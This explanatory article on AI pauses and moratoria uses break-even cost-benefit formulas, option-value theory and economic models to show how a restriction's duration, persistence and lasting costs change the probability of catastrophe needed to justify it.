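# Temporary and reversible AI restrictions: how far they lower the probability of catastrophe needed to justify them

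## What temporary restrictions are and what it means to justify one

A temporary restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) halts some part of AI development or use for a time, with the understanding that it may later resume. Governments can impose these restrictions by law, or developers can adopt them voluntarily. The usual aim is to lower the risk of a catastrophe, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. A temporary halt should have smaller downsides than a permanent ban, so a smaller probability of catastrophe should be enough to justify it. That inference rests on assumptions about the downsides, the protection a halt provides, and politics, any of which can be wrong even if the others are right.

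The best-known proposal for such a halt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014. The institute asked all AI labs to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, though Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter gave no method of verification. If the labs could not arrange the pause quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium, a suspension presented as temporary. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, and work on existing systems could continue. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand others signed early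 on, and the number of signatures has since passed 31,000.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, described the request as a pause "for 6 months", without the letter's "at least". The institute said it was addressing a very small pool of actors, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up with them. Much of the pause's purpose was to make time for new regulators, audits and tracking of computing power, but the institute conceded that these would take longer than six months. It hoped that the labs would use the time to coordinate and that politicians would feel pressure to act.

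No pause followed. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead" six months later, and Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, now spoke of "slowing down" AI. The title of the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) suggests that it had come to read its request as one for a six-month pause, a period that had now ended. A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He could point to a US executive order that directed developers to share safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, since some of these rules were already in preparation. Because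 no lab stopped, the episode provides no evidence about what a pause would have prevented or what its drawbacks would have been.

### The justifying probability

A restriction is worth its cost when the harm it prevents, on average, is at least as large as that cost. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe without the restriction, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, C the cost of the restriction, and e the share of the risk that the restriction removes. If the probability of catastrophe is 4% without the restriction and 3% with it, e is one quarter. The expected benefit is p × e × L. Setting this equal to C and solving for the probability gives

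p* = C / (e × L)

where p* is the justifying probability, or break-even probability: the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the restriction's expected benefit equals its cost. Anyone who puts the probability above p* has a reason to support the restriction, and anyone who puts it lower has a reason to oppose it. A cheaper restriction has a lower p*, and a less effective one has a higher p*. If C is greater than e × L, then p* is above 1 and no probability is high enough.

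Counter-terrorism analysts use the same calculation. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) calculated the net benefit of a security measure as the probability of a successful attack, times the loss, times the reduction in risk, minus the cost of the measure. They then found the attack probability at which the net benefit is zero. Secondary barriers in front of cockpit doors, at $13.5 million a year for all US aircraft, broke even at an annual probability of 0.5%, or one otherwise successful attack every 200 years. The programme that arms pilots broke even at 2%, four times as high, although its budget of about $22 million was less than twice the cost of the barriers. The rest of the difference arises because armed pilots removed a smaller share of the risk. Air marshals, at $1.2 billion a year, would break even only with more than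 two such attacks every year.

US regulators apply the method to rules whose benefits they cannot measure. In Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, the White House budget office tells agencies to ask how small those benefits could be before the rule's net benefit falls to zero. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014), by a former head of the White House office for regulatory affairs, gives an example close to the AI case: a $5 billion rule meant to reduce the risk of a financial crisis that would cost $1 trillion. On these figures, the agency has to judge whether the chance that the rule averts a crisis is above or below 1 in 200. That chance is p times e, so a rule that would stop any crisis is justified if the probability of a crisis is at least 0.5%, while a rule that removes only a tenth of the risk needs a probability of at least 5%.

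Sunstein thinks the method is most helpful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the benefits. For example, someone who cannot say whether the probability of catastrophe is 2% or 20% can still conclude that it exceeds a p* of 0.5%. He grants that without a bound, critics may call the exercise little more than a hunch, and an agency can offer only "conditional justification", a statement of the assumptions under which the benefits would justify the costs.

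This problem is especially likely to arise with AI catastrophe because L may be enormous. If the loss from human extinction is set high enough, p* falls close to zero for almost any restriction that has some effect. People then dispute e and whether the restriction creates dangers of its own, for instance by putting less careful developers ahead. A restriction that adds as much risk as it removes has an e of zero, so no probability of catastrophe can justify it. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomed break-even analysis unless it diverts effort from measuring benefits. The same caution applies to AI, since a low p* does not remove the need for evidence about p or e.

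The cost is uncertain too. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings in response to the 2023 letter, lists delays to drug development, medical diagnosis, education and access to legal services, along with the loss of benefits that nobody can yet foresee. The formula also assumes the decision-maker is neutral about risk, as Stewart and Mueller say governments generally are. A government particularly averse to very large losses would act at a probability below p*.

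### Four kinds of restriction

Two questions separate the kinds of restriction: what happens if nobody acts, and who must prove what in order to change that outcome.

| Kind | If nobody acts | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term | It ends on a stated date | Supporters must show that the need continues |
| Liftable | It continues | Opponents must show that the need has passed |
| Conditional | It continues until the stated evidence or safeguards exist | Those who want to proceed must supply that evidence or those safeguards |
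| Permanent | It continues | Opponents must show that the rule itself is wrong or out of date |

A sunset clause makes a law a fixed-term restriction by having all or part of it expire on a stated date. A conditional restriction has a lift condition, which is the evidence or safeguard required to end it.

Liftable and permanent restrictions both continue by default, and they differ in degree. Officials who impose a liftable restriction have already accepted that it should end eventually, so an opponent has to argue only about the timing. An opponent of a permanent restriction has to win the argument about the rule itself, usually in a legislature. A liftable restriction becomes permanent in effect once officials no longer regard it as provisional. A supposedly temporary restriction's persistence risk is the probability that this happens to it.

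The 2023 letter fits several rows of the table. Read as a pause "for 6 months", it proposed a fixed-term restriction. "At least 6 months" sets a minimum but no maximum, so whether the pause would have ended without a further decision depended on who imposed it. Labs that had paused voluntarily could have resumed in the seventh month without permission, whereas a government moratorium in the same words might have continued until officials lifted it. The Future of Life Institute also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, which is a lift condition. By September 2025 the institute had settled on the conditional form. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

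The campaign group PauseAI had the same preference. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the group rejects the six-month request and asks for an indefinite pause, until there is broad consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. Elsewhere on the page, it says development could resume when "provably safe AI" becomes possible. These are different conditions for lifting the pause, because experts could agree that a system is safe long before anyone could prove it.

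A fixed term avoids the question of what counts as proof, but it creates uncertainty that should be included in C. Brookings warns that as the end date approaches, some people will want to extend the moratorium, others to end it and others to write new rules, and companies will be unable to plan their hiring and research.

The four labels describe a default and a burden of proof, not how long a restriction lasts. Suppose a legislature passes a five-year ban and renews it every time it comes up. The ban never ends, but it is still a fixed-term restriction, because its supporters have to assemble a majority for each renewal and a deadlocked legislature would let it lapse. Now suppose a legislature passes a permanent law and repeals it after a year. The law was still a permanent restriction, and companies may have closed laboratories because they expected it to last, but it bound them for only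 a year. Anyone who calculates C for a ban that is likely to be renewed therefore has to use the length of time it will probably run, not the term written in the law.

### Three senses of "reversible"

Supporters of a restriction often call it reversible, which can mean at least three things. It can mean that someone has the legal power to repeal the rule. Nearly every statute is reversible in this sense, including a permanent ban, so this sense does little to distinguish temporary restrictions. It can also be a prediction that those in power will repeal the rule, or let it lapse, once the reason for it has gone. Or it can mean that the restriction's effects can be undone, so that ending the rule restores what people would have had without it.

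The Future of Life Institute's precedents show how easily people can confuse the legal power to repeal a ban with a forecast that it will be repealed. To support the claim that society has "hit pause" on dangerous technologies before, the institute listed human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics. Legislatures can lift a ban on any of these, but few people expect or want society to resume eugenics. In its FAQ, the institute gave a better example of a pause, the halt to recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Scientists stopped the work, met at Asilomar in 1975, prohibited certain experiments and agreed on rules under which other research went ahead.

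A restriction can also end on time but have lasting effects. If a six-month halt delays a drug by six months, patients who die in the meantime never benefit from it. A harm that remains after the restriction ends is a lasting loss. Conversely, a legislature might never repeal a rule even though repealing it would restore almost everything.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for needing less evidence of danger before a temporary restriction runs as follows.

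1. A temporary restriction costs less than a permanent restriction on the same activity.
2. It keeps enough of the protection that the permanent restriction would give.
3. It ends when it should.
4. Its end restores most of what people lost while it was in force.

Therefore a lower probability of catastrophe is enough to justify the temporary restriction.

In the formula, the lower cost reduces C, and "enough of the protection" means that e must shrink by a smaller factor than C does for p* to fall. The estimate of C depends on the premises about ending and restoring. A legislature underestimates C if it counts on one year of costs and gets twenty, or if it counts on a full recovery when part of the loss is lasting. The conclusion only compares two thresholds, so somebody could accept all four premises and still oppose every AI pause because they think the real probability of catastrophe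 is below even the lower threshold.

The premise that a restriction "ends when it should" fails if the restriction ends too early or too late. Ending too early gives up protection, which lowers e, and PauseAI considers six months too short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that a pause could become a lasting taboo on AI, which would raise C. PauseAI's answer is to state in advance the conditions for resuming.

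## How duration changes the probability needed

Shortening a restriction lowers p* only if it cuts the cost by a larger factor than the protection. If a long restriction costs C₁ and removes a share e₁ of the risk, and a shorter one costs C₂ and removes e₂, the shorter one has the lower p* when

C₁ / C₂ > e₁ / e₂

The loss L cancels out, since both restrictions guard against the same catastrophe.

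Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A permanent ban would cause a loss of 200 and remove 80% of the risk, with the rest remaining because some developers would evade it. A one-year pause would cause a loss of 5 and remove 10% of the risk. An idle pause would halt the same labs for the same year and cause the same loss, but it would remove only 0.5% of the risk because nobody would use the time to make AI safer or to write rules.

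| Restriction | Cost (C) | Share of risk removed (e) | Justifying probability (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 200 | 80% | 25% |
| One-year pause | 5 | 10% | 5% |
| Idle one-year pause | 5 | 0.5% | 100% |

The one-year pause costs a fortieth as much as the ban and gives an eighth of the protection, so its p* is a fifth of the ban's. The idle pause costs the same as the one-year pause but gives only 1/160 of the ban's protection, so its p* is four times the ban's, and even someone certain that a catastrophe was coming would only break even on it.

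Pauses of equal length can differ this much in more detailed models too. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a leading lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research into more capable systems. If the lab continues at full speed, the probability that people lose control of AI is 75%. If it halts capability research for the first 12 months, moves that computing power into safety research and resumes its old path a year late, the probability falls to 15%, which makes e 80%. If research produces no safety knowledge, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by only 4.7 percentage points, and e is about 6%. An idle pause that starts more than 12.8 months into the 18-month scenario increases the risk, because the lab keeps running an already dangerous model during the halt. Gan took the inputs from a forecasting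 group, the AI Futures Project, and describes the magnitudes as judgments, so they are weak evidence about any real pause.

### Costs and protection that do not grow in step with duration

If cost and protection both grew in proportion to duration, p*, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a restriction, would be the same for a month as for ten years. A shorter restriction has a lower p* only if the early months cost less or protect more than later ones.

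Fixed costs make short restrictions harder to justify. A legislature has to draft the rule, inspectors have to learn the job and labs have to wind down their work, however soon they start again. Suppose that 2 of the pause's 5 units of cost are fixed and the other 3 accrue evenly over the year. A three-month pause then costs 2.75 units. If it removes a quarter as much risk as the full year, p* is 11%, compared with 5% for the full year.

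Costs can also grow faster than duration. Researchers and investors may wait a year for work to resume but move on to something else in the third year. If a halt of T years costs 5 × T², one year costs 5 and two years cost 20. If the two-year halt gives twice the protection, its p* is 10%, so in this case the shorter halt has the lower threshold.

Protection can build up just as unevenly over the course of a pause. Many safeguards are useless until they are finished, so a pause that ends before then may have most of the drawbacks of a longer one while providing almost none of the protection.

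In one case in Gan's model, customers' losses grow more slowly than the length of the halt. The lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development and keeps the monthly risk under a fixed limit. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services if the initial halt lasts 7.5 months, and 5.0% if it lasts 12. The second halt is 60% longer, but the loss is only about a fifth larger, partly because a lab that stops for less time has to devote more computing power to safety afterwards to stay under the same limit. Measured over two years instead of five, the losses are 52% and 53%, so the choice of accounting period affects the measured loss far more than the length of the halt does.

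### The chance that a pause becomes permanent

Suppose there is a probability q, the persistence risk, that the one-year pause turns into the permanent ban. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

p* = [(1 − q) × C_pause + q × C_ban] / {[(1 − q) × e_pause + q × e_ban] × L}

If the chance that the pause never ends (q) is 10%, its expected cost is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 24.5, and the expected share of risk it removes is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the pause (p*) is 24.5 / (17% × 1,000) = 14.4%. That is nearly three times the 5% needed for a pause that is sure to end.

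A 10% chance of permanence moves p* almost halfway from 5% to 25% because each outcome is weighted by the protection it contributes. The pause contributes 9 of the 17 percentage points of protection and the ban contributes 8, so p* is 9/17 of 5% plus 8/17 of 25%, which is again 14.4%. Because p* is a weighted average of 5% and 25%, it stays between them whatever the chance of permanence, q. It is 6.5% when q is 1% and 22.8% when q is 50%.

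The same calculation gives the opposite result for the idle pause. A 10% chance that it becomes the permanent ban lowers its p* from 100% to 29%, because with these numbers the ban is a better use of money than an idle year.

The 25% ceiling depends on a never-ending pause protecting as well as a deliberate ban, which it might not do. Officials could leave the rule in place for decades while enforcement weakens, so that only honest developers comply. If a pause that lingers costs 200 but still removes only 10% of the risk, a 20% chance of lingering gives an expected cost of 44 and a p* of 44%.

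### Losses that outlast the pause

If a pause ends on schedule but leaves a lasting loss F, on top of its cost while in force, then

p* = (C + F) / (e × L)

A lasting loss of 3 raises the one-year pause's total loss from 5 to 8, and p* from 5% to 8%. Unlike persistence, this damage adds no protection, so the numerator of p* grows while the denominator stays the same, and p* has no upper limit. A lasting loss of 20 makes the pause as hard to justify as the permanent ban. At 95, p* reaches 100%, and above that no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify the pause.

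The two problems can occur together. If the pause has a 10% chance of persisting and leaves a lasting loss of 3 when it does end, the expected loss is 27.2 and p* is 16%.

### A lower threshold does not make a better policy

A restriction is better than doing nothing when the probability of catastrophe is above p*, but choosing between it and other options requires comparing their net benefits. The net benefit is 100p − 5 for the original one-year pause, without persistence or lasting loss, and 800p − 200 for the permanent ban.

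| Probability of catastrophe | Net benefit of the one-year pause | Net benefit of the permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | −120 |
| 20% | 15 | −40 |
| 26% | 21 | 8 |
| 30% | 25 | 40 |

At a 26% probability of catastrophe, both restrictions pass their thresholds, but the pause is the better choice. The ban becomes the better choice above 27.9%. It costs 195 units more than the pause and removes an extra 70% of the risk, and 195 / 700 is 27.9%. Someone who puts the probability at 30% but chooses the pause because it "needs less evidence" gives up 15 units of expected benefit.

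Gan's fitted scenario includes a similar choice between two versions of a policy of learning first and then resuming development. In the version that reduces services least, customers lose 4.1% of five years of services, and an 8% risk of catastrophe remains. In a stricter version, they lose 13%, and the remaining risk is 2%. Gan does not convert risk into services, so ranking the two versions requires deciding how much a reduction of six percentage points in catastrophe risk is worth.

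### Repeated renewals

If a legislature renews a one-year pause with probability r each year, the pause lasts 1/(1 − r) years on average. That is five years if the chance of renewal is 80%, and ten if it is 90%. Renewal does not change p* as long as each extra year has the same cost and gives the same protection as the first.

Later years will often be worse value. Suppose the first year costs 5 and removes 10% of the original risk, while a second costs 8 and removes a further 6%. The second year alone has a p* of 8 / 60, or 13.3%, but the two years together have a p* of 13 / 160, or 8.1%. A legislator who puts the probability at 10% could defend the two-year pause as better than nothing, but would do better to support the first year and vote against the renewal. A legislature that judges the whole pause at each renewal, including the years already completed, can keep extending it after further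 years have stopped being worthwhile.

### Companies that expect the restriction to lapse

Another objection is that companies will wait out the pause. A lab that expects it to end in a year has reason to keep its staff, order chips and design its next training run so that it can start as soon as the law allows. If this halves the protection of the one-year pause to 5%, p* doubles to 10%.

But waiting also lowers the cost of the halt, because a company and society both lose less if the company keeps its research team than if it disbands it. If the cost also halves, to 2.5, p* returns to 5%. The objection therefore succeeds only if the expectation of a lapse reduces protection by a larger factor than it reduces cost. The objection also applies to a nominally permanent ban that companies expect a later government to repeal.

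In the scenario Gan models, computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that restarts a year late can retrace its old research path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. It can use the difference for safety, customers or catching up. Catching up slightly lowers the risk in the model, because the lab operates each dangerous system along the way for less time. That result assumes that making the same advance faster adds no danger. If haste is dangerous, the rush after a halt could add risk. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's warning that chips left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast burst of progress when the agreement ends. The model also takes the growth in computing power as given, so it doesn't account for companies stockpiling chips because they know when the halt will end.

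### What a year of delay would cost

All of these thresholds depend on C, and published work gives little reason for confidence about its size. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats lost economic growth as the price of not running AI. In his model, society should run AI for another year as long as

δ × v < g

where δ is the probability that a year of AI use causes human extinction, g is the growth from that year, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a typical valuation of a year of life is $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. He sets g at 10%, far above the historical 2%, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The break-even risk is then 10% / 6, or about 1.7% a year.

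The same ratio puts a lost year of AI on the scale of the running example. If L is 1,000, the year costs 1,000 × g / 6. Estimates of g differ enormously. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts it at 0.7. At the other extreme, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an optimistic assumption of 30% growth a year. Treating productivity growth as growth in consumption gives these rough figures:

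| Growth lost in a year without AI | Cost when L = 1,000 | p* if the pause removes 10% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% (Acemoglu) | Under 0.17 | Under 0.17% |
| 0.7% (Aghion and Bunel) | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 10% (Jones) | 17 | 17% |
| 30% (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | 50 | 50% |

The cost of 5 in the running example corresponds to losing 3% growth. Economists who agreed on how dangerous AI is and what a pause would do could still disagree about p* by a factor of 300.

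These figures assume that the economy never recovers the lost growth. The economist Clancy calculates in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* that an extra 0.1 percentage points of US growth for a single year is worth $30.6 billion in that year, or $90 per person. Because later growth builds on the higher level, the total comes to about $1 trillion. Krier (2026) applied this to proposals for an AI pause, which he thinks should require strong evidence. The $1 trillion figure applies to a pause that leaves the economy permanently behind. If AI development catches up within a few years, the loss is much closer to $30.6 billion.

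Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies apply, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. A pause that cuts a 1% risk by a tenth is then worth $10,000 per person. If the pause costs 0.7 percentage points of growth, Clancy's figures imply a loss of about $630 per person when the economy recovers after a year and about $20,000 when it never does. The pause is therefore worth its cost if the economy recovers after a year, but not if it never recovers. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a Covid-19 mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doubts that this was the optimal amount.

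The date of a pause also affects how much growth it gives up. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the large gains arrive late because production depends on "weak links", tasks that people still have to do and that hold everything else back. Conversable Economist summarises the implication as *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The dangers may come sooner, since an AI that is superhuman only at software could already help someone attack the financial system. In that case, an early pause would avoid much of the danger and give up little growth at the time. It could still sacrifice a lot of income later if it moves the whole growth path back, delaying the eventual boom by a year. The size and timing of that boom are very uncertain, as growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 in one of Jones and Tonetti's two projections, while incomes become infinite around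 2060 in the other.

Another approach is to count lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might prevent most such deaths. If it prevented all of them at once, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million more deaths, or roughly 0.75% of the people alive. To save at least that many lives, the delay would have to lower the probability that everyone dies by at least 0.75 percentage points. A pause that removes 10% of the risk would do this if the probability is at least 7.5%, but a pause that removes 0.5% of the risk would fall short even if catastrophe were certain. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and giving weight to future generations would raise L and lower these thresholds.

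Estimates of the probability needed to justify giving up AI altogether vary even more. Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence immediately increases average life expectancy, compared with never launching it, unless the probability of annihilation exceeds about 97%. He assumes that success would extend remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts the limit at 0.28% for a one-off extinction risk, because in its baseline extra income matters much less to people as they grow richer. Jones's 2023 results also depend heavily on how quickly the value of extra income declines. If it declines slowly, society should run AI for 40 years at a 1% annual risk, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it declines faster, society should run AI for only 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. At a 2% annual risk, society should not run AI at all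 in either case. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds growth from sources other than AI to the model, which weakens the case for accepting high risks because people who forgo AI still become richer.

Jones also warns that the benefits and dangers of AI are correlated, because the kind of AI that could transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. An estimate of p* that assumes 10% or 30% growth should therefore be compared with the probability of catastrophe from an AI powerful enough to produce that growth. This probability may be much higher than the one for today's systems.

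## Waiting in order to learn

The thresholds so far take the probability of catastrophe as given. People who disagree about a pause often disagree about that probability, and a pause might give them time to find out who is right. If it does, waiting can be worthwhile even for someone who thinks AI is probably safe.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this reason for waiting as it applies to developing natural land. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) reached a similar result. Developers can postpone building, but they cannot restore the land once they have built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building now brings a gain of 10 this year. After that, there is a 60% chance of a further gain of 100 and a 40% chance of a loss of 80. Everyone will know which by next year.

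Building now has an expected gain of 10 + 60 − 32 = 38. Waiting, and building only if the news is good, has an expected gain of 60% × 100 = 60. A developer who forgot that news was coming would value waiting at only 28, the probability-weighted average of the two later outcomes, and would build at once. The difference of 32 is the option value, which is what the developer gains by keeping the choice open until the news arrives. It equals the 40% chance of bad news times the loss of 80 that the developer would then avoid.

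Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the general formulas behind this calculation. They warn that, contrary to a common misreading, waiting can be the worse choice even though option value is never negative. If the first year's gain were 40 instead of 10, building at once would bring 68 and waiting would bring 60.

### What evidence is worth in the running example

In the running example, a catastrophe costs 1,000, a permanent ban costs 200 and removes 80% of the risk, and a one-year pause costs 5. Suppose that AI is dangerous with probability p and otherwise safe, and that dangerous AI will cause the catastrophe unless something prevents it. If AI is dangerous, a ban avoids an expected loss of 800 and costs 200, so it is worth 600 net.

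We assume that a ban would come too late after another year of unrestricted development. The pause keeps the ban available and, with probability s, provides decisive evidence of which kind of AI it is. We leave out the pause's direct protection to isolate the value of learning.

If p is below 25%, a legislature with no new evidence would not ban AI. The pause helps only if AI is dangerous and the evidence arrives, which gives an expected benefit of p × s × 600. The pause is worth its cost when p is at least

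p* = 5 / (600 × s)

If p is above 25%, the legislature would ban AI based on what it already knows. Evidence might then save 200 by showing that a ban is unnecessary. This happens with probability s × (1 − p), so pausing before deciding is better than an immediate ban as long as 200 × s × (1 − p) is more than 5.

| Chance that the pause brings decisive evidence (s) | Pausing is better than going ahead if p is above | Pausing is better than an immediate ban if p is below |
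|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 50% |

A pause that is certain to settle whether the danger is real is justified at almost any probability of danger. If the pause has only a 5% chance of settling the question, it is justified only when the probability of danger is fairly high, but not so high that the legislature should impose the ban without waiting. Evidence is most useful when the probability of danger is 25%, because the legislature is then undecided and a mistake in either direction would do serious harm.

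Real evidence is seldom decisive, and weaker evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose p is 10% and researchers use the pause to run a test that raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous AI but also for 40% of safe AI. An alarm would raise the probability of danger to 20%, still below the 25% needed to justify a ban. The legislature would not ban AI whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing. If the test gave false alarms for only 10% of safe AI, an alarm would raise the probability to 50%, and the test would be worth 36, compared with 60 for a perfect one.

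### When a pause keeps options open

This reasoning assumes that going ahead would close off a later ban. If the legislature could impose the same ban just as effectively next year, and the evidence would arrive anyway, it could let development continue and respond when the evidence came. The pause might still prevent harm during the year, but it would have no option value.

Let c be the probability that a year of going ahead makes a later ban impossible. If the evidence is equally likely to arrive with or without the pause, p* becomes 5 / (600 × s × c). With a 20% chance of evidence, p* is 4.2% if going ahead is certain to rule out a later ban, 8.3% if the chance is 50%, and 42% if it is 10%. The formula doesn't apply above 25%, so in the 10% case no probability below 25% justifies a pause for learning alone.

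Some steps in AI development are harder to reverse than others. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded or make its competitors forget how to build it. A pause therefore has the most option value just before an irreversible step.

Restrictions can close options too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. For example, a country cannot easily convert specialised equipment that it turns out not to need to other uses. Similarly, the economist Charles Kolstad argued that a country that invests in pollution controls and then learns that the damage is small cannot immediately get its investment back.

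If a pause never ends, no one can make use of good news. Suppose the chance of decisive evidence is 20% and the chance that the pause becomes the permanent ban is 10%. The expected net benefit is then 0.9 × (120p − 5) + 0.1 × (800p − 200), and p* rises from 4.2% to 13%. Anyone who supports a pause to keep options open should therefore care a great deal about whether it can end.

### Why expecting to learn can favour less caution

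Expecting to learn more can justify either more or less caution in the meantime. In Arrow and Fisher's setting it justifies more, because the choice is all or nothing and the benefits are proportional to the amount of development. Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gave a general condition that determines which, based on the future loss from doing a little more of the risky activity today. The prospect of news favours caution if that loss is larger on average when people's beliefs will depend strongly on the news than when their beliefs will stay the same, and it favours doing more today if the loss is smaller on average.

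Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, apply this condition to a good that may be toxic. People consume it in two periods, and the damage comes in the second, in proportion to the amount accumulated. The paper compares two societies with the same initial beliefs about the toxicity, only one of which expects scientists to learn more before the second period.

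That society has two opposing reasons to change its behaviour today. Because it will be able to adjust its later consumption to the evidence, it expects to be better off and has less need to be careful now. But its later consumption will also vary more, high after good news and low after bad, and a cautious society prepares for that by cutting back early.

For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, the second reason wins when

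P > 2A

Here A is absolute risk aversion, which measures how much people dislike a gamble, and P is absolute prudence, which measures how much more they save when their future becomes less certain. If v is the value people get from consumption, then A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″.

Economists often assume that when consumption rises by 1%, the value of a little more consumption falls by a constant γ%. Then A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x at consumption x, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. In one of Gollier and colleagues' simulations, with γ at 0.5, better information reduces first-period consumption from 10 to 4. First-period consumption falls below 2 if people cannot remove what has already accumulated. With γ at 2, better information increases first-period consumption when people can remove it, and has mixed effects when they cannot. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from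 0.1 to 100, a range too wide to show which case is realistic.

In Jones's models, a high γ makes society less willing to risk extinction for growth. The two results are compatible because a society with a high γ may have good reason to be very cautious about AI, even though expecting to learn more makes it slightly less cautious than it would otherwise be.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* defends the older view. Its analytical and numerical results suggest that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised. It finds an exception when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods (a high γ in the standard model).

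How much this complication matters for AI depends on the harm. Releasing a model that nobody can recall is close to the all-or-nothing choice that Arrow and Fisher studied, so the prospect of better evidence strengthens the case for waiting. Harms that build up gradually with use, such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI, are closer to the toxic good. For these harms, expecting better evidence next year could justify either more or less use today.

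### Learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about a new technology simply by waiting. The technology grows faster than the old one, and every sector of the economy can adopt it. It may bring a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate, so each year without one makes people more confident that none will come.

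A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds

μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck after a disaster)

where μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The gain grows as the technology improves, and μ falls as quiet years pass. Adoption should therefore begin with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and speed up later.

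In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20% and its average arrival time at 20 years. If disaster struck, half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grows at 2% a year. If the new one grows at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows at 3.8%, almost 60. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, so a short delay at the start loses relatively little.

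With these numbers, their rule implies that no sector should adopt the slower-growing technology for about the first 18 years. This is weaker support for a long moratorium than it seems, because much of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting gives up almost nothing at first. Learning is also slow. Ten years without a disaster lower the probability of one from 20% to 13%, and twenty years lower it to 8%.

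In the model, private companies adopt a technology such as AI too early because they ignore part of the damage it does to others. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a regulator can improve on this by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while letting other sectors use it freely.

The model also does not directly support a halt to training. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so slower adoption never slows research. People also learn at the same rate whether every sector uses it or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might in reality increase the risk or speed up the learning.

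### Learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reverses the assumption about learning, so that a regulator finds out whether AI is harmful only by letting people use it. If AI is harmful and people adopt it at a fraction x of full scale in the first of the model's two periods, the regulator discovers the harm with probability x. Greater use produces more evidence and, if AI is harmful, more damage.

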